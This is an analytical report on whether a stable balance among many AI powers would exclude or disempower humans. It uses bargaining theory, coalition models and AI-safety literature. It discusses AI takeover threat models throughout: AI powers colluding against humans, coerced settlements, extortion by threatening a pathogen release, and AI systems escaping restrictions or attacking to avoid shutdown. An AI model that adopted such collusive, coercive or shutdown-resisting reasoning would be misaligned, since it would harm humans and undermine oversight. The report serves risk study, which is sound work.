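# Human exclusion without conflict in a stable order of many AI systems

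## What a balance among AI systems is and why humans may stand outside it

People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether one AI system will end up in control of the world or many will share it. If many share it, a further question is what will happen to the humans who live among them. An AI power is an AI system, or a group of copies acting as one party, that is strong enough that the others must take it into account. In one possible world, a handful of AI powers sell one another chips and electricity, sign agreements about territory, and inspect one another's sites to check compliance. Each keeps enough weapons that none of the others expects to gain by attacking it. Humans live in this world too, but they are not party to the agreements and could do nothing to upset them.

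Peace among the AI powers does not determine what happens to humans. The AI powers might conquer them, using force to take what they own. Humans might also be excluded, losing resources and influence without any use of force because the parties that matter no longer need or consult them.

### Balance, stability and outsiders

The phrase "balance of power" comes from the study of relations between states. In *Balance of Power*, Campbell and Burns cite a definition in which no nation becomes strong enough to impose its will on the rest, and they complain that the phrase mixes a description of the world with an ideal for it. This report uses the phrase only as a description, without implying that a balance is good for anyone. AI systems are in balance when no system can dominate the rest, because the others could resist or combine against it.

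A balance among AI powers is a stable equilibrium if no power gains by leaving it on its own and if it recovers from small disturbances. In a stable equilibrium, if one power builds a new weapons factory, the others arm themselves or form alliances until an attack again looks unprofitable. Equal strength alone does not guarantee stability. Powell (1996) describes a long dispute among scholars of war over whether peace is more stable when power is evenly distributed or when one side is much stronger. He cites a statistical finding by Mansfield that war was least likely at both extremes, when power was distributed very evenly or very unevenly.

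*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) distinguishes stability in which no nation's existence is threatened from stability in which no nation's resources are. Under the first, a country could still be reduced to a small remnant. Even resource stability, as described in the later book by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, allows the distribution of wealth and power to shift when some economies are more vigorous than others. A party whose economy grows slowly could therefore become insignificant in a system that counts as stable in both senses.

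A model in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) helps explain the position of those outside the balance. Each player has some amount of power, and no institution can enforce promises. Any coalition with more than half of the current group's power can throw out everyone else and divide the resources. The players look ahead, so nobody joins a coalition that would later throw them out.

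In an invented example, three AI powers have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could throw out the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and throw out its partner. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three stay.

If we add humans with a strength of 0.5, the three AI powers hold 12 of the 12.5 units. They can foresee that they will be safe from one another once the humans are gone, so they exclude them. In this case, the mutual restraint that protects the AI powers also makes it safe for them to act together against an outsider.

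The humans do much better with a strength of 1.5. Together with the weakest AI power they outweigh the middle one (4.5 against 4), so these three can form a coalition in which no member can turn on the others. That coalition has 8.5 of the 13.5 units, a majority, and it throws out the strongest AI power. Its members prefer this to throwing out the humans because removing the strongest party leaves each of them a larger share. A weak party can therefore do well in a balance if another party needs it to hold a third in check.

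The model probably exaggerates the danger because it assumes that the AI powers can expel humans completely and lose nothing by doing so. If the players divide resources in proportion to strength, removing humans, whose strength is 0.5, raises the strongest AI power's share from 40% to just under 42%. A modest loss from removing them would cancel that gain. Still, the example shows that peace among the AI powers does not by itself make humans safe.

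### The claim that many AI systems protect people

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have tried to supply the connection in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether the future will have one dominant superintelligence or several. They tentatively judge that several would be safer. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a general AI system that plans strategically and seeks power, and they suppose that each new AGI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humans have a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AGIs survives, about ten percent of them will be friendly, so humans will have advocates among them.

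If each of twenty independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But the systems may not be independent. Developers who use similar methods and data may make the same mistakes, so the twenty systems could turn out nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned, and having twenty of them would add little protection. It is also unclear how much one aligned system in twenty could get for its human clients. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves say that a "critical mass" of aligned systems is needed.

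Their other argument is that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same even among AI powers that care nothing for them. The humans with strength 1.5 are in this position, but the analogy no longer helps humans if they become too weak for their support to change who can outweigh whom.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a danger particular to a world of many AI systems, which is that humans become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between the systems. They conclude that the fewer such wars there are, the better this world looks for humanity. This conclusion treats peace among the AI systems as more or less automatically good for humans, which contradicts the bystander objection.

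The same objection applies to a related optimistic argument. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that "mutually-powerful" agents tend to settle into arrangements other than subjugation or eradication. That may well be true of powerful AIs, but it applies to humans only if they too are powerful enough that the AIs have to take them into account, which is the point in dispute.

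### The bystander objection

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that a balance of power does not seem to help if AI systems collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. He grants that the "balance of power" argument, which holds that no single actor can bring down civilization if many companies and governments have AI, is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new weapons. But if AI systems coordinate against humans, he argues, what matters is their number and resources compared with ours. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

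His argument is about conquest. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity and leaves the question of why they would for later. Anyone who doubts that rival AI systems would join a war on humans can therefore dismiss the argument.

The bystander objection proper assumes less, only that AI powers make agreements with one another and leave humans out, without any plan against humans. Yudkowsky (2022) states it briefly in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AGI. He claims that twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, have an obvious equilibrium in which the twenty cooperate with one another and not with humanity. He offers only thin support for so confident a claim. His reason is that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences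 and so cannot take part in their schemes for coordination.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give a fuller account of why humans might not qualify as partners. They start from a game in which each of two players submits a computer program to act for her. The programs are in a "program equilibrium" if neither player, having seen the other's program, wants to replace her own. One can similarly ask whether anyone would gain by replacing a person in an economic role with a machine. The answer may often be yes, they argue, because the person may be too slow or may decide worse, and because she cannot open her mind to inspection the way a computer can produce a record of its internal processes.

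Agreements can depend on whether each side can inspect the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so cooperation normally breaks down. Critch showed earlier that programs able to read each other's source code and prove theorems about it can cooperate even there, because each can check in advance what the other will do. Critch and Krueger suggest that a machine economy that ran on such proofs might exclude humans, who have no source code to share, simply because their trustworthiness is hard to prove mathematically.

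As a possible repair, they suggest that researchers look for a program that predicts a human's behaviour very well and is in equilibrium with the AI system, which would give the AI system a reason to rely on the human. They acknowledge the worry that any program suited to this role would have to be very unlike a person. They also warn that the same research could help someone build AI populations that interact stably with one another but poorly with humans.

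All of this is a research proposal, and there is no evidence yet about how AI powers would behave. People trade every day with others whose minds they cannot read, relying on deposits, reputations and courts. An AI power could deal with humans the same way if it were worth the trouble. So being unable to prove good faith probably excludes humans only in combination with something else, such as having little to offer.

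### Gradual disempowerment

The idea that humans might stop being needed comes from a separate debate. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them, which it contrasts with a sudden AI takeover. The paper's central claim is that these systems have served people fairly well because they could not run without people, and that this protection weakens as machines take over the work. Nobody has to seek power for this to happen, and according to the paper, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop it. That debate usually starts from companies and governments adopting AI under competitive pressure, while the debate about many AI systems starts from parties that could destroy one another. The two debates are connected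 because showing that AI powers would not fight still leaves open what would happen to humans.

### What the question takes for granted

The question of whether a balance of AI powers would exclude humans arises only under three assumptions. The first is that several AI powers exist. The second is that they are far more capable than humans at getting and keeping resources, since otherwise humans would be one more party to the balance. The third is that they are not fully aligned with humans, though some may give human welfare some weight for its own sake. Nobody has observed such a world, so most conclusions about it rest on formal models and on analogies with states and firms.

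The first assumption is itself in dispute. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who hope for several AI systems, built a model that can easily yield one. The first AGI attacks as soon as it can and the second prepares its defence as soon as it can. The first wins if

AT < LT + DT,

where AT is the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, LT is how far the second system lags behind it, and DT is the time the second needs to plan and set up a defence. A defender thus has to make up its lag as well as match the attacker's speed. In one of their illustrations the lag is a matter of months, while attack and defence take days, with defence about twice as fast. The probabilities they assign on that basis give at least a 92% chance of a single winner. These are example inputs, and the simple model also rules out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that AGIs would often have reason to fight,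 but they accept that if a leader had enough to gain from trade to keep a bargain, several systems would be more likely to survive.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several AI systems to survive anyway. Millidge argues that no system will pull far enough ahead to dominate, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time and material to build, and the leading developers are close together. In the attack model, a small gap between developers means a short lag, but a short lag does not save a defender who needs longer to prepare than the attacker does.

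A balance could also end by agreement. Two AI powers that distrust each other might design a joint successor to enforce their treaty and hand control to it, leaving only one power. If humans had no part in the treaty, its terms would not oblige the successor to look after them.

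## Conquest and exclusion defined

Humans could lose a territory to AI powers by losing a war (conquest), by signing it away to avoid a war (coerced settlement), or by selling it piece by piece and finding a generation later that they cannot afford to buy any of it back (exclusion). The terms classify these losses by how they happen, even though the map might look the same afterwards. They don't indicate how badly off humans end up, since a peaceful loss can be fatal and people can still live comfortably after a conquest.

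### Three ways of losing

In a conquest, AI powers use force to take resources or control from humans. In a coerced settlement, humans give up resources or control because AI powers threaten force, and no fighting follows. In exclusion, the parties that matter do without humans, and no one uses or threatens force.

The economist Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, explains why threats deserve their own category. Brute force takes a thing directly and works if the taker is strong enough. Coercion gets the victim to hand the thing over, so it depends on what she fears and whether she believes giving in will spare her. Threats work best when nobody has to carry them out. Schelling's example is Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, although the threat of violence made the Danes submit. A coerced settlement between AI powers and humans could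 look just as peaceful, and the AI powers might never need to state the threat.

Schelling adds that brute force can achieve only what requires no cooperation from the victim. AI powers that wanted humans to run mines or reveal passwords would therefore have a reason to threaten them. If they wanted nothing from humans, they would have less reason to make threats, though they might still push humans aside or ignore them.

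Threats also differ from offers. As *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* explains, someone whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, while someone whose promise succeeds has to keep it. A useful test for the recipient is whether refusing leaves them worse off than if nobody had approached them. A farmer who turns down a bid for her land still has her farm, but a government that turns down an ultimatum may lose its cities.

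### Survival, resources and influence

Three measures describe the outcome: whether humans survive, what resources they have, and how much influence they keep over the decisions that shape the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a similar set but replaces resources with a society's capacity to sustain or rebuild itself. It sensibly holds that people keep influence only if they can, through their institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They need not supervise every action of every machine.

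Exclusion could in principle end in extinction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to it in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even as the economy produces more. Producers then abandon resource-intensive goods for people in favour of more profitable AI-centred business, and the supply chains that people need to stay alive deteriorate. Entertainment might still be nearly free. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, from general-purpose AI through job losses to people being unable to afford basic needs, and classes it as unintentional and involving many agents.

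Both works describe scenarios but give no evidence that the last steps would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that any argument for extinction has to explain why nobody survives, even though people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Food prices don't affect a subsistence farmer who buys no food, as long as she keeps her land and the climate lets her farm it. So extinction by exclusion requires that even people like her lose their land or the ability to farm it.

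AI powers might conquer humanity by seizing every army and data centre in a day and disarming people, yet leave them with more wealth than they had before. Coerced settlements could leave people anywhere from badly off to well off, since the terms depend on what the stronger side wants.

A scale that measures only outcomes does not capture these differences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events by severity and persistence. "Deviation" covers events too minor to count as a national threat, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent events of the greatest severity, such as extinction. A war of extermination and a famine that nobody intended would both count as strict if they killed everyone. This scale helps a government decide how much to worry, but it gives little guidance on what to prevent.

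### Power over people and power to act

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power". One party has "power over" another if it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things, including building a good life.

Power over others is not always bad for them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. He calls illegitimate power over others domination, which necessarily disempowers someone. Power to act need not disempower anyone. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while her patients also become able to do more. Bales therefore rejects the quick argument that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it, because the argument shifts from power to act to power over people.

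AI systems that gain power to act can harm humans by taking scarce resources or by making the world less habitable. Exclusion can therefore occur without any motive for conquest, since AI systems might want land and energy even if humans could neither help nor hurt them. They would want control over humans only if human labour were useful or human resistance dangerous.

Bales thinks the most radical losses would require AI systems with goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative. He mostly sets aside interactions among many systems, but he notes that many systems with modest goals could together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field. Exclusion in a world of many AI powers might therefore not require any one of them to have insatiable goals.

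Bales's vocabulary also helps describe a future in which humans stay rich but decide almost nothing. He calls the loss of people's capacity to build good day-to-day lives "incapacitation", and humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation "disenfranchisement". In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People on Earth could still marry, study and run their towns, but they would be largely disenfranchised because they would have no say in almost everything civilisation went on to do.

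Bales leaves open whether that is a serious loss, which is partly a question of value. Disenfranchisement also removes a practical safeguard, because many decisions are now made by people who want humanity to continue. If the AI powers later decided to take the Earth as well, humans could object but could not change that decision.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same loss from the human side. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires being able to sense what is happening, decide and intervene, having enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and keeping the parts of the system working towards compatible ends. Humanity has no central authority that does this, and its goals emerge from culture, markets and institutions, yet it sometimes acts as a unit. For example, people noticed that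 the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban.

Under this definition, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This could happen in a balance of power, because the AI powers may hold one another in check so thoroughly that nobody controls the whole system. Chin and colleagues also argue that AI can affect which goals people choose, for instance through feeds and chatbots that shape which ideas spread. People could then get everything they ask for and still have lost some of their control.

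The definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control, and conclude that people's ability to recover is what matters. Anyone who claims that humanity has lost control therefore needs to specify who has lost it, over what, and whether they could get it back.

### Six cases

Suppose AI firms outbid people for farmland because a plot that yields $1,000 of food a year would yield $10,000 a year as a site for solar panels. The owner sells willingly and profits, but each sale makes food scarcer for people who own no land and have to buy what they eat. This is exclusion, because nobody threatened the seller and the buyers had no need to consult the people who ate the crop. Some humans, like the landowner here, can profit from the exclusion of others.

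If humans accept an ultimatum that threatens force, such as "Give us your ports or we will bomb them," the result is a coerced settlement, however generous the terms. Bargaining theory helps explain why AI powers might prefer such a settlement to war. An ultimatum such as "Give us your ports or we will stop selling you medicine" threatens only to withdraw from trade, so a loss that follows from it counts as exclusion, though patients who depend on the medicine may see little difference.

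A ban on training new models is harder to classify. AI powers might impose one if they feared that humans would build new rivals. Bales notes that AI systems could remove the danger from humans by restricting access to a few technologies, much as governments do now. If humans comply because they expect punishment, the ban is a coerced settlement. If the AI powers raid laboratories and destroy the chips, they are taking control of an activity by force, which is conquest on a small scale. Schelling draws the same distinction with prisons, which succeed at confining criminals when they hold many prisoners and at deterring crime when they hold few. The ban could leave human survival and most human resources untouched, but it might greatly reduce human influence because humans could no longer produce an AI system on their own side.

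Humans could become well-kept pensioners without a say by losing a war, accepting an ultimatum, or drifting out of work and politics while their investments grew. Whether this counts as conquest, coerced settlement or exclusion depends on which of these happened. In each case, they would do well on survival and resources but have almost no influence. In Bales's terms, they would have lost their say over civilisation while keeping the capacity to live well. They may also be subject to domination, since someone else could stop the pension.

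If instead a few humans direct the AI systems and ignore everyone else, the result is power concentration. Humanity as a species has kept its influence, because humans still choose the direction, but most individual humans have lost theirs. Almost any other arrangement might have represented the majority better, and their daily lives could resemble those of people excluded by AI powers. The remedies would differ, however, because human rulers can be persuaded or overthrown, and they may care about their relatives. If the AI systems would carry on even after the rulers changed their minds, the rulers are figureheads and the AI systems have excluded them too.

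Waste heat that makes a region uninhabitable is the hardest case to classify, because it physically harms people although nobody attacks them. It counts as exclusion if the heat is a by-product of industry and the AI powers did not consult the residents, but as conquest if they heated the region to drive people out. An AI power that foresees the harm and continues anyway falls between the two, because it is not using heat as a weapon but the residents might reasonably call its conduct violence. The classification would also change if residents tried to switch off the machines and guards stopped them.

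### The force behind property

The strongest objection to the whole scheme is that property is also held by the threat of force. Suppose the farmer has sold her land and a hungry neighbour climbs the fence to take food. Guards will remove him, by force if he resists. Courts and police enforce every sale, lease and debt in this way. On this view, AI powers that acquire the world through markets also hold it by threat, and "without conflict" means only that nobody has resisted.

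Schelling's own analysis supports the objection. He describes the criminal law as resting on the power to hurt, since societies mostly deter offenders with punishment rather than surround everything with walls and guards. He also warns that violence is most successful when people threaten it and never use it. An orderly property system could rest on this kind of unused threat.

One reply is to ask whether the loss would have happened if the stronger side had been unable to use force. The farmer would still have sold, because she preferred the money, but the government facing an ultimatum would have kept its ports. Force therefore explains only the government's loss.

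The reply does not work for the hungry neighbour. He never agreed to the sale, and only the threat of removal keeps him from the food. Defenders of the distinction can say that the guard is applying a general rule that also keeps AI firms off land humans still own. That matters if AI powers respect the rule when it protects humans, but it does little to help someone who owns nothing.

The objection is also weaker against losses of influence. Two AI powers threaten nobody when they sign a treaty without asking any human. The same is true of companies that stop hiring people or governments that stop needing people's taxes.

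The distinction between conquest and exclusion is therefore narrower. Exclusion means that AI powers do not use force or threats to obtain what humans lose. Force may still exist elsewhere in that world, and the loss may still be unfair. "Without conflict" describes events only while people accept the rules. Kulveit and colleagues note that even keeping order and collecting taxes depend mostly on voluntary compliance. AI powers with machines to do the policing would depend on it much less, and their enforcement could quickly become harsh if people stopped complying.

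Any forecast of exclusion therefore includes a forecast about resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make matters worse. He expects people to react to what they believe is coming, perhaps before the technology arrives. His historical parallels are suggestive but do not show that resistance would succeed. But if people resisted and AI powers responded with force, a process that began as exclusion would end as conquest or a coerced settlement.

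### Different warnings, different defences

Because the routes can overlap, it may seem pointless to keep them apart. The practical reason is that people who watch only for an attack could miss exclusion altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point with a simple identity. Let E be a permanent existential outcome and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

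In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and a catastrophe has a 30% chance of leading to a permanent loss. This adds 3 percentage points to the total risk. If there is no catastrophe, there is a 10% chance that humans permanently lose their influence through gradual change, which adds another 9 points. An assessment that considered only catastrophes would put the total risk at 3% instead of 12%. The split between catastrophe and gradual change does not exactly match the one between conquest and exclusion, since a famine caused by high prices would be exclusion but also a catastrophe.

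Signs of a coming conquest would include AI systems acquiring weapons, escaping restrictions or coordinating in secret. Defences include limits on what AI systems can access, the ability to shut them down, and weapons that would inflict heavy losses on an attacker. Bales suggests that if humans could retaliate after a first strike, even selfish AI systems might leave them enough for a modest civilisation. Coerced settlement calls for much the same defences, but the warning may be subtler, with humans starting to make concessions without a fight after the military balance has shifted.

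Such a deterrent does not stop an AI firm from buying land. The signs of exclusion are economic and political, such as a falling share of income going to people, land and energy prices rising faster than human incomes, and decisions that human institutions can no longer reverse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide the change, because people might get richer even as their share of economic influence shrinks. They also expect firms and individuals who anticipate automation to invest less in human skills, so the decline could begin before machines take over the work. Possible defences include broad ownership of capital, redistribution, and institutions that keep the practical ability to replace AI systems.

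In its early stages, exclusion may look like ordinary inequality between people who have good AI systems and people who do not, rather than a contest between humans and AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, argues that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. It distinguishes the distorted beliefs or inauthentic value judgements that can arise in such use from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and structural. Governments might respond to the inequality with cash transfers, which would protect the losers' resources but would not by themselves restore any of their influence.

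## Why AI powers may settle instead of fighting, and what a settlement leaves humans

War destroys resources, so two AI powers that can both predict roughly how a war between them would go have a reason to divide the disputed resources without fighting. An AI power and a human government have the same reason. But each side's share depends on what it could have won by fighting, so humans who would almost certainly lose should expect a small share.

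### A deal both sides prefer to war

The political scientist Fearon (1995) made this argument in *Rationalist explanations for war*. He showed that, under very broad conditions, there is a peaceful bargain that would suit both governments. He was answering colleagues who thought that rational governments sometimes fight because no such bargain exists.

Suppose two sides dispute some resources, and the winner of a war would take them all. Each side's expected gain from fighting is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the resources, minus its own losses from fighting. The two chances add up to one, so the expected gains add up to the value of the resources minus both sides' losses. A peaceful division avoids those losses, so it can give each side what it expected from war and leave something over to share.

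Let R be the resources, p the first side's chance of winning, and c1 and c2 the two sides' losses from fighting. The first side prefers peace if it gets more than pR − c1, and the second prefers peace if the first gets less than pR + c2. Both sides therefore prefer peace when the first side's share is between those limits, a range of width c1 + c2.

Suppose two equal AI powers dispute solar farms worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so any split that gives the first power between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. If the first power already holds 45, neither can improve its position by attacking. If it holds only 30, it can credibly threaten war until the other hands over at least 10 more, so the threat changes who owns the farms even though no war takes place.

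The argument assumes that neither side enjoys fighting or gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide the resources finely enough to reach a split within the range.

### Why wars still happen

Fearon thought essentially two things could keep rational sides from reaching such a deal, and he discussed a third that he found less convincing. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each gains by exaggerating. If the two equal AI powers each believe they have a 65% chance of winning, each insists on at least 55 of the 100, and no division can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but neither has much reason to believe the other, and revealing a secret weapon may make it useless.

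Another is the commitment problem, in which a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. The political science blog post *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to guarantee it will not exploit its later strength, and a declining state that would like to accept the guarantee. Both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

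The third is that some stakes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Powell (2006) argues that this is also a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could avoid fighting by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Two AI powers would face the same problem if they could build only one joint successor and wanted different goals for it.

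No one can use these explanations to forecast a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why one dispute turned violent is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory is more useful for comparing situations, for example by asking whether a change widens or narrows the range of acceptable deals.

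### When one side is far weaker

Now suppose that an AI power disputes the same 100 with humans, who would win a war with probability 0.02. Whoever wins, the AI power would lose 1 by fighting and humans would lose 2. The AI power expects 98 − 1 = 97 from a war, and humans expect 2 − 2 = 0. Humans can get at most 3 of the 100 in a settlement, because the AI power would rather fight than leave them more.

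If humans hold 50 at the start, the AI power can demand 47 or more of that, and humans do better by giving way than by fighting. When rational parties agree about their chances in a fight, the theory predicts a coerced settlement like this one, with little fighting and terms that humans would hate.

Humans may not get even 3. Neither side would go to war to change an outcome between 0 and 3, and where the settlement falls in that range depends on who bargains better. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, humans would get 1.5. If the AI power could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, humans would get barely more than nothing.

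The most an AI power would concede in a settlement is humans' chance of winning a war times the resources at stake, plus what the AI power would lose by fighting. Humans' own expected losses affect only the least they would accept, which falls as those losses grow. Humans therefore have almost no bargaining strength when a war would be catastrophic for them but only an inconvenience for the AI power.

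Humans could get more from a settlement if a war would destroy some of what the AI power wants. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes the damage from a war as the fraction of the resources that it destroys. If a war with humans would destroy a fifth of the 100, the AI power could expect only 0.98 × 80 = 78.4 from fighting, so humans could keep as much as 21.6 in a settlement with the same 2% chance of winning a war.

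Bargaining theory compares a deal only with what each side would have if bargaining failed, called its disagreement point. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that humans' disagreement point can be worse than what they had before AI existed, so a peaceful deal that both sides accept can still leave humans poorer than they were then.

### What a rival AI power changes

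An AI power that sends its forces against humans is more exposed to other AI powers. Suppose a rival would exploit the distraction and so raise the AI power's war losses from 1 to 15. The AI power then expects 98 − 15 = 83 from fighting, so humans can keep up to 17 of the 100 in a settlement, even though their chance of winning is still 2% and even if the rival doesn't care about them. This is the strongest argument that a balance of power protects people who are not part of it.

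Humans lose this protection if the AI powers agree among themselves first. If the rival promises to stay out of the war, the cost falls back to 1 and the most that humans can hold falls back to 3. The two AI powers can then share 14 units that humans might otherwise have kept. Each might take 7, and humans would still have no reason to fight.

Such an agreement has its own commitment problem, because the first AI power knows that its rival may attack anyway once it has committed its forces. Distrust between AI powers is therefore useful to humans. If AI powers could make binding promises, for example through the code-checking programs that Critch and Krueger discuss, it would be easier for them both to avoid wars with one another and to collude against humans.

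Humans could try to prevent the collusion by paying the rival to maintain its threat. They would pay up to 14, the difference between holding 17 and holding 3. But the first AI power would also pay up to 14 for the rival's neutrality, since that is what it stands to gain. Both sides would raise their bids until the rival collects nearly all of the 14, leaving humans with about 3 whichever side wins.

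More rivals would improve humans' position. If any one of five rivals could inflict heavy losses on the first AI power in a war, that power would have to satisfy all five, while humans would need to keep only one on their side. The rivals might then compete to protect humans and accept less in return. But a general treaty in which all the AI powers promise not to interfere in one another's dealings with humans would remove this advantage at once.

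A rival AI power can also stop protecting humans without any such treaty. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* adds a third actor to the bargaining model of war and studies when a state joins the weaker side and when it joins the stronger. In the version that runs over time, changes that lead an ally to switch sides may cause war. Humans who depended on a rival's self-interest would have to worry about every change in relations between AI powers, even those unrelated to humans.

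### Trade and legal rights

So far, the AI power gains from humans only what it can take. Two proposals are meant to make peace more attractive by letting AI systems benefit from dealing with people lawfully.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a model in which humans and a misaligned AI system can each attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes switching the system off, retraining it or taking full control of it. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

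Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, and they are also capable and pursue goals that sometimes differ from the public's. A promise not to switch an AI system off would be less effective, they argue, because humans could not credibly commit to it as the system grew more capable, and because one side would gain only what the other lost. Trade can benefit both sides. Humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and many small exchanges of this kind could eventually be worth far more than a successful attack.

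On the payoffs above, lasting peace beats the 5,000 from a surprise attack only if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's value from peace. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Trade makes peace possible in this model, but each side must also expect the other to choose it.

Rights for AI systems would also give them some reason to obey the law. A system that expects humans to shut it down anyway has nothing to lose by breaking the law, but one with property and a future income could lose both.

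Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Their argument also excludes "high power" systems, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. They expect that many impressive systems won't be high power in this sense, partly because of comparative advantage. Even an AI system that does everything better than people may leave minor tasks to them if its time is better spent on other work.

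Having many AI powers helps with the first limit, because somebody would be left to punish the breach. An AI power that relied on contracts might act against one that broke a contract with humans, if it feared that its own contracts would be next. But the second limit becomes more serious, because AI powers far more capable than humans could get most of what they wanted by trading with one another. They would have strong reasons to keep the peace among themselves that would not extend to humans. If trade with humans added only 50 to the 3,000, the 5,000 from a successful attack would look attractive again.

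Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues more broadly that AI systems with unusual goals would usually gain more from compromise than from violence. He imagines a system of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. Stealing would risk deactivation, which would end its paperclip production, but if it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips. In the discussion under the post, he cites Fearon for the view that wars come from failures of bargaining, not from differences in values alone.

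The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Barnett that a bargain of Fearon's kind can amount to extortion. His example is an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic pathogen, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Both sides would prefer a deal in which people pay the system not to release it, but that system or another could come back five minutes later with a larger demand. Byrnes extends the example to AI systems that collectively threaten a war. As they stood to lose less from a war and humans had less to offer, the deal would worsen for humans until they received only a painless death in return for not resisting, which is still technically better for both sides than fighting.

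Byrnes's objection is stronger in a world of many AI powers. If humans make concessions to one power in return for its promise to stop making demands, that promise does not bind the others. He also warns against relying on enforcers who have no attachment to the rules, since a broad coalition could agree to change the rules at humans' expense.

Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doubts that it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI systems would make the economy so much larger. He thinks humans could still secure something like a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledges that he has not fully defended this. If people went from holding all wealth to holding 3% of it, the total would have to grow more than 33-fold for them to be as rich as before. They would also need to keep that 3% while the total grew, which depends partly on whether property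 law lasts.

He argues more persuasively that as a group loses influence, harming it becomes easier but also less useful. Few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who do not control governments or stand in the way of most people's plans. If the comparison holds, AI powers would have little motive for a war on humans who had already lost most of their power. But those humans would be safe because nobody needed to take them into account, so the comparison offers little comfort about exclusion.

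### Misjudged odds and missing limits

Goldstein thinks that rational AI systems and humans would still face an unusually high risk of war, partly because they would struggle to agree on who would win. Test scores don't show how likely an AI system is to win a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and the weapons might be digital. Germs and poisons that kill people might not harm computers. AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently from humans, and they may bluff. Humans may also be overconfident, since many doubt that AI systems could ever act for their own purposes, and a government that is certain it will win will see no point in negotiating.

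Small errors matter more when the range of acceptable deals is narrow. Between the two equal AI powers, peace fails only if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 120%. For humans with a 2% chance of winning, the range is only 3 units wide. If they mistakenly believe their chance is 6%, they will insist on at least 6 − 2 = 4, and the AI power will refuse. So the prediction that humans will surrender quietly depends on their knowing their chance of winning almost exactly.

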